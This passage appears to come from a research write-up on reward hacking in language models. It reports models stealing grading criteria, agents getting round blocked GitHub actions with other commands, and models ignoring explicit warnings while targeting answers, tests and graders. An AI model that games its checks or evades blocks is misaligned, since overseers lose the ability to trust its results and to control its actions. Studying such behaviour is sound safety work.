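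Studies seem to disagree about how persistently models look for exploits. Yudelson and Ivanov's models tended to try one hack and stop. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early set of tasks, using various elaborate methods to steal the grading criteria. In another case, Qwen's developers blocked certain GitHub actions, and agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Results from small training experiments may therefore understate how persistently more capable models will look for exploits.

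Implanted beliefs about the grader strongly changed how the late o3 checkpoint behaved, but in the toy environment a model from the same stage of training sometimes ignored explicit warnings. This is probably because a model can dismiss a sentence in a prompt as a bluff more easily than something it has learned from thousands of documents. The warnings also didn't state that following the hint would lower the reward, so a model that cared only about its score had little reason to obey them.

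The observations agree on one point with the experiments, where outright reward tampering was rare. The models in these cases targeted answers, tests and grading criteria, all of which come before the reward in the causal chain, and none tried to change the number that training uses.
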